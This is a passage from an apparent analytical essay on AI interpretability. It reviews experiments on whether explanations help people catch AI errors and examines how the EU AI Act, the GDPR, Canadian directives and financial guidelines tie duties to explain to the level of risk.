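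Experts don't rank opacity among the top risks either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. Among 24 risks, "lack of transparency or interpretability" ranked outside the top five both for expected severity and for how many experts chose it as a top concern. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks scored highest for severity.

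More of the experts claimed expertise in this risk than in any other (163), so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain this result. They gave each of the 24 risks, including this one, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts in a risk tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, so the ranking may be more reliable than the percentages.

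Like the Reddit complaints, a ranking of separate risks is a poor measure of how much opacity matters, because opacity does most of its harm by hiding other faults. An expert who fears that nobody will notice an AI system pursuing the wrong goals could count this under misalignment, which was a separate item on the list. Opacity could therefore make several of the higher-ranked risks worse without ranking high itself.

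### What stated preferences can show

Surveys and juries are good evidence of what people would accept. Applicants want advice on how to improve, while transplant patients mostly want a good match, and this difference matters if institutions owe people reasons for serious decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation for everyone in all circumstances might go against citizens' wishes and interests, and that policymakers should consider different rules for different fields.

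People's answers are weaker evidence of what they would do. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided relying on a joke recommender they saw as opaque, even though they knew it was more accurate than humans. People may therefore be less willing to follow an opaque medical system than the jurors' votes suggest. The juries and all of Nussberger and colleagues' studies also took place when few people had much experience of using AI directly, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

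Preferences can't show whether an explanation would help anyone catch a wrong dose. In the camera experiment, people preferred the explanations that made their judgments worse, and patients or doctors could do the same. The jurors' votes don't show that an unexplained system is safe either. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, not to match real systems. They also told jurors that System C was better than human experts, which a hospital would have to establish for its own system.

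## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

To test whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to give people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, explain it to only some of them, and count how many wrong answers each group accepts. In most such experiments, explanations have not helped people catch errors, and they have often made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations have helped mainly in tasks where they made the answer easy to check.

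### How the experiments work

In the usual design, a participant looks at a case such as a loan application, sees an AI system's answer, and makes the final decision. Some participants also see an explanation. The researchers know the correct answer to each case and make sure the AI gets some wrong. This gives four possible outcomes: the participant accepts a correct answer, rejects a correct answer, accepts a wrong answer, or rejects a wrong answer.

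| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct decision | Overreliance |
| **The person overrides it** | Good advice wasted | Error caught |

The safety case for explanations depends on the results in the right-hand column. Explanations should lead people to override more of the wrong answers, as measured by *q* in the expected-cost model, without overriding many more of the right ones.

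Accuracy of final decisions alone can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right in 75% of cases, and an explanation makes people follow it 8 percentage points more often in every case. Accuracy rises by 4 points (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8), even though people catch fewer errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them follow advice more often would have raised their scores.

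A similar problem affects experiments in which the AI is much better than the participants. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that explanations in such experiments may simply persuade people to trust the AI blindly, and that the AI would have done better still alone. Fok and Weld prefer a stricter test, complementary performance, which requires a person and an AI together to do better than either alone. A team can be more accurate than its AI only if the person corrects some of the AI's mistakes.

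Fok and Weld also object to calling every accepted error a failure of judgement. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even in the rare case where it is wrong. That is a fair defence of the person's judgement, but the number of accepted errors still matters for safety, because a patient can receive the wrong dose even when it was sensible to trust the tool.

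### Early results

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used an AI about as accurate as the participants, to avoid the problem of the AI outperforming them. Across three datasets, people with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase this improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

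*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) tested simple models whose calculations people could read, which makes it more relevant to Cynthia Rudin's recommendation. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see how the model reached its prediction. For one apartment with a true price of $649,000, the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. Seeing the calculation made participants less able to detect and correct large mistakes like this one, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This suggests that letting users see a model's calculation isn't enough to protect them from its mistakes, but it doesn't count against developers reading a model before release, as the IBM team did with its resignation model.

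*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment, with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. According to HealthDay (2023), the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the likely cause. Two descriptions came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. Six came with AI predictions, which some clinicians saw with explanations and others without.

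According to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, predictions from a standard model, together with explanations, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

These explanations contained evidence of the fault, because they highlighted irrelevant features that the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Fok and Weld had suggested that it should be a cause for concern if a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Clinicians may not have recognised the highlighted bone as a warning. They may also have seen a reason to distrust the AI's answer but still not known the right diagnosis.

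No patient was at risk in this experiment, so the clinicians may have been less careful than they would be on a ward. But they were the kind of people who would use such a tool, so the result is more relevant to dosing than one from a study of apartment prices.

Explanations have added little for specialists reading scans either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had most influenced those predictions. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it identified as most rigorous compared how well 118 people without medical expertise understood, trusted and liked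 different explanations, so it is weak evidence of whether doctors would catch errors.

### Used cars and persuasive explanations

In two experiments from 2026, fluent explanations written by language models did not help people catch errors. Earlier experiments had used highlights and feature lists instead.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars on a German website were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had examined the photographs and technical details. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

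| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, but the experiment is too small to show that explanations had no effect on catching errors. Given the margin of error, the true override rate with explanations could be roughly 32% to 44%. Even at 44%, explanations would help people catch only about 4 more errors in every 100, far fewer than the 20 assumed in the expected-cost example.

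Explanations did improve people's final decisions, because people had been rejecting a lot of good advice. Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice more than twice as often as they overrode wrong advice. Even the most accurate group, which was right 66.9% of the time, would have done better by always following the AI. A company could truthfully advertise that its explanations improved decisions, and a buyer could easily take this to mean that the explanations helped people catch mistakes.

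Mishra and colleagues also showed some people two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. People followed the overall advice more often when the verdicts agreed, but their behaviour didn't change when the verdicts disagreed. Across all cars, seeing the separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant fall. However, the researchers had chosen cars for which agreement between the verdicts was no sign of accuracy. This made the task harder, because outside the laboratory agreement between two sources is often a good reason for confidence.

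In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an explanation matters. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some saw only this prediction, while others also saw an explanation that the model wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

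None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they had explanations, but the increase was clearly significant only for the neutral style. The most persuasive text may have put people off because its language was exaggerated and manipulative. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. This happened even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision, which gave them more chance to discover the AI's weaknesses than most doctors would get.

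Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) which found that AI predictions improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

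Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They illustrate this with a maze. If an AI only says that a maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than solving the maze.

The form of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. A reader can verify that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm if the AI highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so. But if an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the highlights may look convincing even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can only find out by reading the whole review.

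Explanations that list influential features have the same weakness. Fok and Weld describe two ways in which they fail:

- The AI may give a wrong answer for a plausible reason, so the explanation raises no suspicion.
- The AI may give a right answer for a bad reason, so a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even if they don't, they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

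To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, explanations clearly led to complementary performance, and all five used explanations that Fok and Weld classify as making verification possible. These explanations helped people solve mazes or answer factual questions. None of the other 24 explanations allowed verification. In 21 of those cases there was no complementary performance, and in the other three, people also achieved it without explanations.

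The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. The pattern would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had classified the explanations. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could help people catch some errors without making them more accurate than the AI.

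Their account is also less hopeful than Buijsman's view that earlier explanations failed because they never gave people real understanding. A judge could understand exactly how a system had weighed a defendant's age and record and still not know whether the defendant would reoffend. People can't use an explanation to verify a prediction that depends partly on chance and future events.

Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If an explanation shows a valid route through a maze, it doesn't matter whether it reflects how the AI found the route. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's faults and give people unjustified confidence in it. Both can be right, since an unfaithful explanation can help a doctor check one patient's dose but mislead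 an engineer who wants to know how the AI will treat other patients.

Often a person can check only part of an answer. If a drawn route crosses a wall, that route fails, but there may still be another way out. A doctor could redo the arithmetic of the Calvert formula in seconds without noticing a wrong estimate of the patient's kidney function. For capecitabine, the most useful explanation might be a line giving the patient's DPD result or stating that there wasn't one. It would let the doctor check one of the things that can make the dose fatal, though it wouldn't prove that the dose was right.

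### When people bother to check

An explanation can help people catch an AI's errors only if they use it to check the AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people check more when an explanation saves them more effort. Across five studies, 731 people decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted a route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

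In the first study, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check the route. In a large maze, checking is much less work than solving, so the explanation makes it practical to check the AI's answer instead of trusting it.

The second study replaced the drawn route with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These gave the same information but were tedious to follow, and people who received them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who received no explanation. In the third study, overreliance fell to zero when the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result suggests that people reject an AI's answer when they can easily see that it is wrong.

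The last study measured how much people valued explanations by offering them more money to work without them. Participants gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 to keep a highlighted route than to keep written directions, a difference worth less than two cents.

These results suggest that explanations failed in many of the earlier experiments because they took too much effort to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in some experiments, people had to read an argument that took about as long to follow as the original question took to answer. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible break in a wall. When a dosing tool overlooks a missing gene test, a list of sensible factors shows no visible sign of the error.

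Designers can also force people to think, such as by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. People did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. There is a similar conflict between satisfaction and good choices in film and camera recommendations.

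### Experiments that vary complexity

If the need for interpretability rises with opacity, explanations should help more when a system is harder to follow. Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019) tested something close to this in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, using a computer game. Each of 35 players steered a character across a grid that eight computer-controlled characters were also crossing. Rules on a sheet of paper determined who had to give way. The game had three versions, with two, four and nine rules. Everyone played one round with hints that explained who had priority and one round without.

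Hints improved players' scores when there were nine rules and lowered them when there were two. Players with nine rules also benefited more than those with four. Raymond and colleagues conclude that Rosenfeld and Richardson's scale of when explanations are needed should account for a system's complexity.

The size of these effects is very uncertain because each version had only 11 or 12 players. More importantly, the computer-controlled characters never made mistakes, so the hints could help people play well but not catch errors. The system wasn't really opaque either, since players had all the rules and the facts they needed to apply them. A hint saved them from having to work out which rule mattered, much as a highlighted route saves people from having to solve a maze.

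The apartment experiment came closer to varying opacity, because it showed the model's calculation to some people and hid it from others. People who saw the calculation were worse at catching large errors. The results are compatible if an explanation's value depends on how much work it saves. A short hint about nine rules reduces the work, while a full display of a model's calculation gives people more to read. A complex system may therefore create more need for explanation, but showing users more of its complexity is unlikely to meet that need.

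### Experiments that vary the stakes

Vasconcelos and colleagues also ran a fourth study, in which 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents per correct answer. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. Highlighted routes also helped, but the researchers did not report whether they helped more at 50 cents than at one cent. The study therefore supports the idea that people are more careful when more is at stake, but it doesn't show whether higher stakes make explanations better at exposing errors.

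A larger set of experiments varied both the stakes and the AI advice, but gave no explanations. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that a particular language model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

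The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly in those three experiments. In the first two, people could choose whether to ask for the AI's answer. In the third, it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the stakes | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
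| AI shown automatically | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

The money made people with AI advice more accurate in every experiment, and they asked for the advice less often when they had a choice. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, while people with AI declined 2%. Money raised the rate for people with AI to only 8%.

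Financial incentives had no clear effect on the accuracy of people without AI in two of the three experiments, probably because wanting to be right doesn't help people remember a fact such as the colour of a uniform. People with AI could improve by ignoring bad advice. A doctor who is afraid of harming a patient may likewise become more suspicious of a dosing tool, but without a way to check the doses, she may not get better at telling which ones are wrong.

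The film experiments make AI advice look worse than it usually is, because the AI was nearly always wrong and following it was bound to reduce accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues chose this design to rule out sensible reliance on a good tool as an explanation for people's trust. They say it is unclear whether people would be as unwilling to admit ignorance if the AI were usually right.

### How far small payments can stand in for danger

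Ten cents for each correct answer wasn't trivial to the participants. A perfect score on the six film questions earned 60 cents, more than the basic payment of £0.30. That such sums changed behaviour suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. But they are tiny compared with a patient's life, and the trend doesn't show that a doctor would accept almost no wrong advice when a life is at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether larger stakes, or a threat to someone's reputation, would have closed more of the gap.

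The harm from a real error differs from a lost bonus in kind as well as size. The participants stood to lose their own money, whereas a dosing error harms someone else. A doctor may be legally responsible for the error, and Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their overreliance on automated aids. However, legal responsibility could also make a doctor rely more on an approved tool, if following it is easier to defend than overruling it. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to high-stakes work, partly because people weigh losses differently from gains.

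High stakes and professional training clearly don't remove errors of judgement. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite survey estimates that the rate of diagnostic error in medicine is around 10–15% and that three-quarters of those errors have cognitive causes. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues were trained but weren't treating real patients, while the maze solvers could do their task without expertise, though they had money at stake. None of these experiments combined explanations, wrong advice, trained users and a real risk of harm. Researchers could hardly run one that did, because they would have to knowingly let some patients receive the wrong treatment.

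The frequency of errors is easier to overlook than the stakes. The simulated AI in the maze studies was wrong one time in five, and participants had seen it make mistakes during training, so they had good reason to stay alert. If a dosing tool made a serious error once in 10,000 doses, a doctor who used it ten times a day would encounter one about every four years. By then the doctor might have read thousands of explanations for correct doses and stopped reading them closely.

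## Laws and standards that tie explanation to risk

Governments legally require explanations for some AI systems, although most experiments have not shown that explanations help people catch errors. The rules generally require more explanation for serious decisions than for trivial ones, but they differ on which systems to cover, what organisations must explain, and whether the explanation should go to the user, an inspector or the person affected.

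These rules reflect what legislators and regulators judged necessary. They aren't evidence that explanation reduces harm. Preventing errors is often only one of their purposes, and some also rest on the moral argument that institutions owe people reasons for serious decisions.

### How the EU decides which systems are high-risk

The European Union's AI Act (*Règlement (UE) 2024/1689*, 2024) applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that an outside body must assess before sale. Under the 2024 text, a chemotherapy dosing tool would normally be high-risk as medical software.

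A system is also high-risk if its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes screening job applicants, marking exams, deciding who receives public benefits, and judging whether people can repay a loan. The entry on loans excludes software that detects financial fraud, which Robbins also thought needed no explanation.

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by date, or prepares material for a person to assess. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to evaluate things like work performance or finances. A program that ranks job applicants therefore could not be exempt.

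None of these tests depends on how opaque a system is. Opacity matters only in determining whether the Act applies, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and not those that only carry out rules written by people. The Calvert formula for carboplatin doses is therefore outside the Act, but a short scoring rule that a computer learned from data could be subject to the same duties as a huge neural network with the same use.

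Classification also depends on what the developer intends the system to be used for. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a doctor asks it for a dose, although a hospital that turned it into a dosing tool could take on a developer's duties. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce serious risks. Those rules don't require anyone to explain how a model reached a particular answer.

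Developers have little official help in applying Article 6. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still under consultation in May 2026.

### Whether Article 13 requires an explanation

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether this requires the system to explain its outputs.

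The argument for a demanding reading rests first on the word "interpret". A doctor who sees only a recommended dose and the system's average accuracy can follow the recommendation or ignore it, but has little basis for interpreting it. The Act's preamble supports this reading. It cites the opacity and complexity of some AI systems as a reason for requiring transparency, and adds that organisations should be able to understand how a high-risk system works.

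But most of Article 13 concerns the instructions that come with a system. These must cover its purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous, and how people should oversee it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer can apparently sell a high-risk system that has no such ability. The Act doesn't ban opaque models, and Article 86 deals separately with explanations of individual decisions.

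The less demanding reading seems closer to the text. It would let the vendor of a dosing tool comply by providing good instructions, without explaining any single dose. In the capecitabine case, that might be enough if the instructions listed every input the tool could take. Instructions would help much less with a fault that nobody had discovered when the vendor wrote them.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the duty can be stricter for some high-risk systems than for others. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

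That is a sensible response to the experiments on overreliance, but awareness may not be enough. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians followed biased predictions even when the explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also holds that oversight works only if organisations design it well. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter approaches for the rest.

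### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Neither article applies yet. The high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

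The reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that EU lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Technical standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" into specifications that developers can build to and assessors can check. The dispute over Article 13 may therefore be settled by a standard rather than by a court.

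The high-risk duties will apply to software that screens job applicants eight months before they apply to medical dosing software, even though a dosing error could kill someone. However, medical software already has to meet its own safety rules, while hiring software has often had no comparable check.

### A right to explanation over a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase whose meaning lawyers disputed for years.

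The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic data about CK equal weight. It also sent CK a score that suggested very good credit, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

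An Austrian court decided in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK a sufficient explanation. The company provided nothing more, and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the decision because they thought the company had already done enough. CK went to court again, where an expert said that to check whether the explanation was true, she needed the mathematical formula, the value it gave to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores that the same method had produced over a year.

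The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The judgment addresses all three sources of opacity that Burrell described. A company that wants to keep its method secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also struck down an Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets ahead of access. The requirement for plain language helps people who lack technical knowledge. The court also held that a company must meet its duty even when a system is hard to explain because it is complex.

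The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Dun & Bradstreet's reference to equal weighting did not explain why a customer with an apparently excellent score had failed. The court said the company would have to account for this discrepancy if the Austrian court confirmed it.

But a company could probably meet the court's standard without understanding its model very well. It can change one characteristic at a time and rerun the model to see how different data would have changed the result. The customer might learn that a different address would have got her the contract, and could then object to the use of addresses. Neither she nor the company would necessarily know why the model treated addresses that way, or what else was wrong with the model.

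The stakes in this case were low, since the contract would have cost €240 over two years, far less than taking the dispute through several courts. The court treated the right mainly as a way for people to give their views on an automated decision and contest it. It didn't weigh the price of the contract against the effort of explaining the refusal, as Beaudouin and colleagues would. The expected-cost model would still give some support to the ruling if the same fault affected thousands of customers, or if one bad score could also keep CK from getting a loan or a flat.

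Regulators have begun to enforce duties to explain automated decisions. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) discusses a €492,000 fine on a financial company that had not properly explained why it automatically rejected credit card applications.

### Decisions that a person makes with AI

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, so it usually doesn't apply when a doctor or manager considers a system's advice and then decides. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by covering significant decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. According to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, the organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

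Lawyers differ on how much Article 86 of the AI Act adds to the GDPR. Clyde & Co consider it broader because it covers more decisions and includes the system's role in them. On De Cooman's reading, if a person effectively reviews each decision in advance, the AI Act's right to an explanation replaces the GDPR's but doesn't extend to the system's logic. A lender could then tell an applicant that a score had counted heavily against them without explaining how the system had calculated it.

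If a manager reviewed a rejected job applicant's case, the applicant gets an explanation that the GDPR would not have guaranteed. A borrower, however, may get a less informative explanation than CK did because a bank employee checked the decision.

Article 86 also leaves out patients in cases like the dosing example. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, but not systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products. A job applicant can therefore demand an explanation under Article 86, while a chemotherapy patient generally cannot. The citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry would probably have approved of this difference, since they thought explanations mattered more in recruitment than in diagnosing a stroke. But if the right to an explanation rose with the stakes, the patient would have the stronger claim. Other law may still entitle the patient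 to information, for example when they consent to treatment.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The delay that Cuatrecasas describes applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those delayed until December 2027.

### Canada's four impact levels

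The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes closer to a sliding scale. It applies to federal institutions that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. An institution must assess a system's likely impact before using it, and the resulting level determines many of the institution's duties. The table shows the main ones in the 2023 version.

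| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact of decisions** | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| **How long effects last** | Brief and reversible | Short-term and probably reversible | Ongoing and hard to reverse | Perpetual and irreversible |
| **Explanation** | General description on a public website | Reasons for each person who is refused a benefit or service, or who faces regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
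| **Who can make the final decision** | The system | The system | A person only | A person only |
| **Expert review** | None | At least one expert, or a peer-reviewed article | At least two experts, or a peer-reviewed article | Same as Level III |
| **Special approval** | None | None | The institution's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The duty to explain rises only once, between Levels I and II. Above Level II, the directive adds other safeguards, such as a human decision-maker and more senior approval, but someone facing an irreversible decision has no right to a fuller explanation than someone facing a decision with moderate effects. The drafters seem to have treated explanation as a basic requirement for any decision that matters and relied on other measures for the greatest risks.

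The Secretariat later proposed more specific explanations. Under its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), institutions would have had to tell refused applicants the principal factors behind the system's output, such as the weights of certain factors, and how officials had used that output. The requirements would have been the same for Levels II to IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency among the improvements.

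### How Canada scores risk and opacity

An institution finds a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, which the Secretariat describes in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

Unlike Article 6 of the AI Act, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire scores opacity as well as the harm a decision can do. According to the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), it includes questions about whether the algorithm will be a trade secret and whether its process will be difficult to interpret or explain. But the whole section on the algorithm is worth at most 15 points, about 9% of the total. Opacity can therefore move a system up a level if its score is already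 close to the threshold, but it can't make a low-impact system high-impact.

Adding up points also limits how much the stakes can raise a system's level. The sections on the decision and its impact are worth 60 points together, or 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible score on both, and no points elsewhere, would be at Level II and could make final decisions alone. Real systems will score some points in the other sections, but even with half of the remaining 109 points, this one would reach only 68%, which is Level III. In the expected-cost model, by contrast, a large enough loss can justify an explanation however well the system does in other respects.

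The way uncertainty is handled is also questionable. The Secretariat tells institutions to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one. An institution that doesn't know whether a vendor's algorithm is difficult to explain would then get the same score as one that knows it is easy to explain. Questions about opaque systems are harder to answer, so this instruction could give some of the most opaque systems a lower score than they deserve.

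The tool also takes 15% off the risk score if an institution earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards. A risk score of 80% would drop to 68%, moving the system from Level IV to Level III. One of the safeguards is a system's ability to produce reasons for its decisions, so interpretability can reduce an institution's other duties.

A published assessment shows how much the rating depends on the institution's own answers. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts recalculations of employment insurance claims, of which there are about 300,000 a year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise a person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the programme can close those that would change nothing. The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I.

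The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The department answered that its process would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but later in the same questionnaire it said the system could not produce reasons for its decisions when required. These answers may be compatible, because someone can understand how random forests work in general without knowing why one produced a particular result. But the first answer kept the risk score down, and the second would matter more to a person whose claim the model wrongly closed.

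According to the department, the worst outcome is that the model closes the claim of someone who should have received more money. Staff check some closed claims at random, and they recalculate a claim if the person asks about it. But Level I doesn't require the department to tell people that a system is involved or to explain individual decisions, so that person may not know to ask. Random checks are a better safeguard than explanations on request because they don't depend on anyone suspecting an error.

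### Banks and insurers

Financial regulators are mainly concerned with harm to institutions. In *Guideline E-23* (2025), Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) sets out how banks and insurers should manage the risk that a model will cause them losses or damage their reputation. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027.

Each institution must give its models a risk rating, which determines how closely people review and monitor them and how senior the person who approves them must be. Models with negligible risk can be exempt from most of these requirements. The rating can reflect the size of the business a model affects, the model's effects on customers, and its complexity and autonomy. Complex models are usually more opaque, so a model that is harder to follow may get a higher rating even if the same amount of money is at stake.

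The guideline also allows explainability requirements to vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and potential impact on customers and others. This is close to the principle that more risk calls for more interpretability, but the guideline sets no minimum for any rating. Each institution decides how much explanation a model needs, and independent reviewers confirm that it has enough. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* letter to the industry reports that institutions had asked for more guidance on explainability and that OSFI added some.

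These rules can permit opaque models. OSFI tells institutions to consider whether "black box" models need other controls, and lets them approve a model with known weaknesses if they have compensating safeguards or can justify its use. A bank might limit the size of the loans that such a model can approve, or hold more capital against its mistakes. This approach is sensible for financial losses, which a bank can absorb, but it would be harder to justify for drug dosing, because financial reserves can't undo a patient's death.

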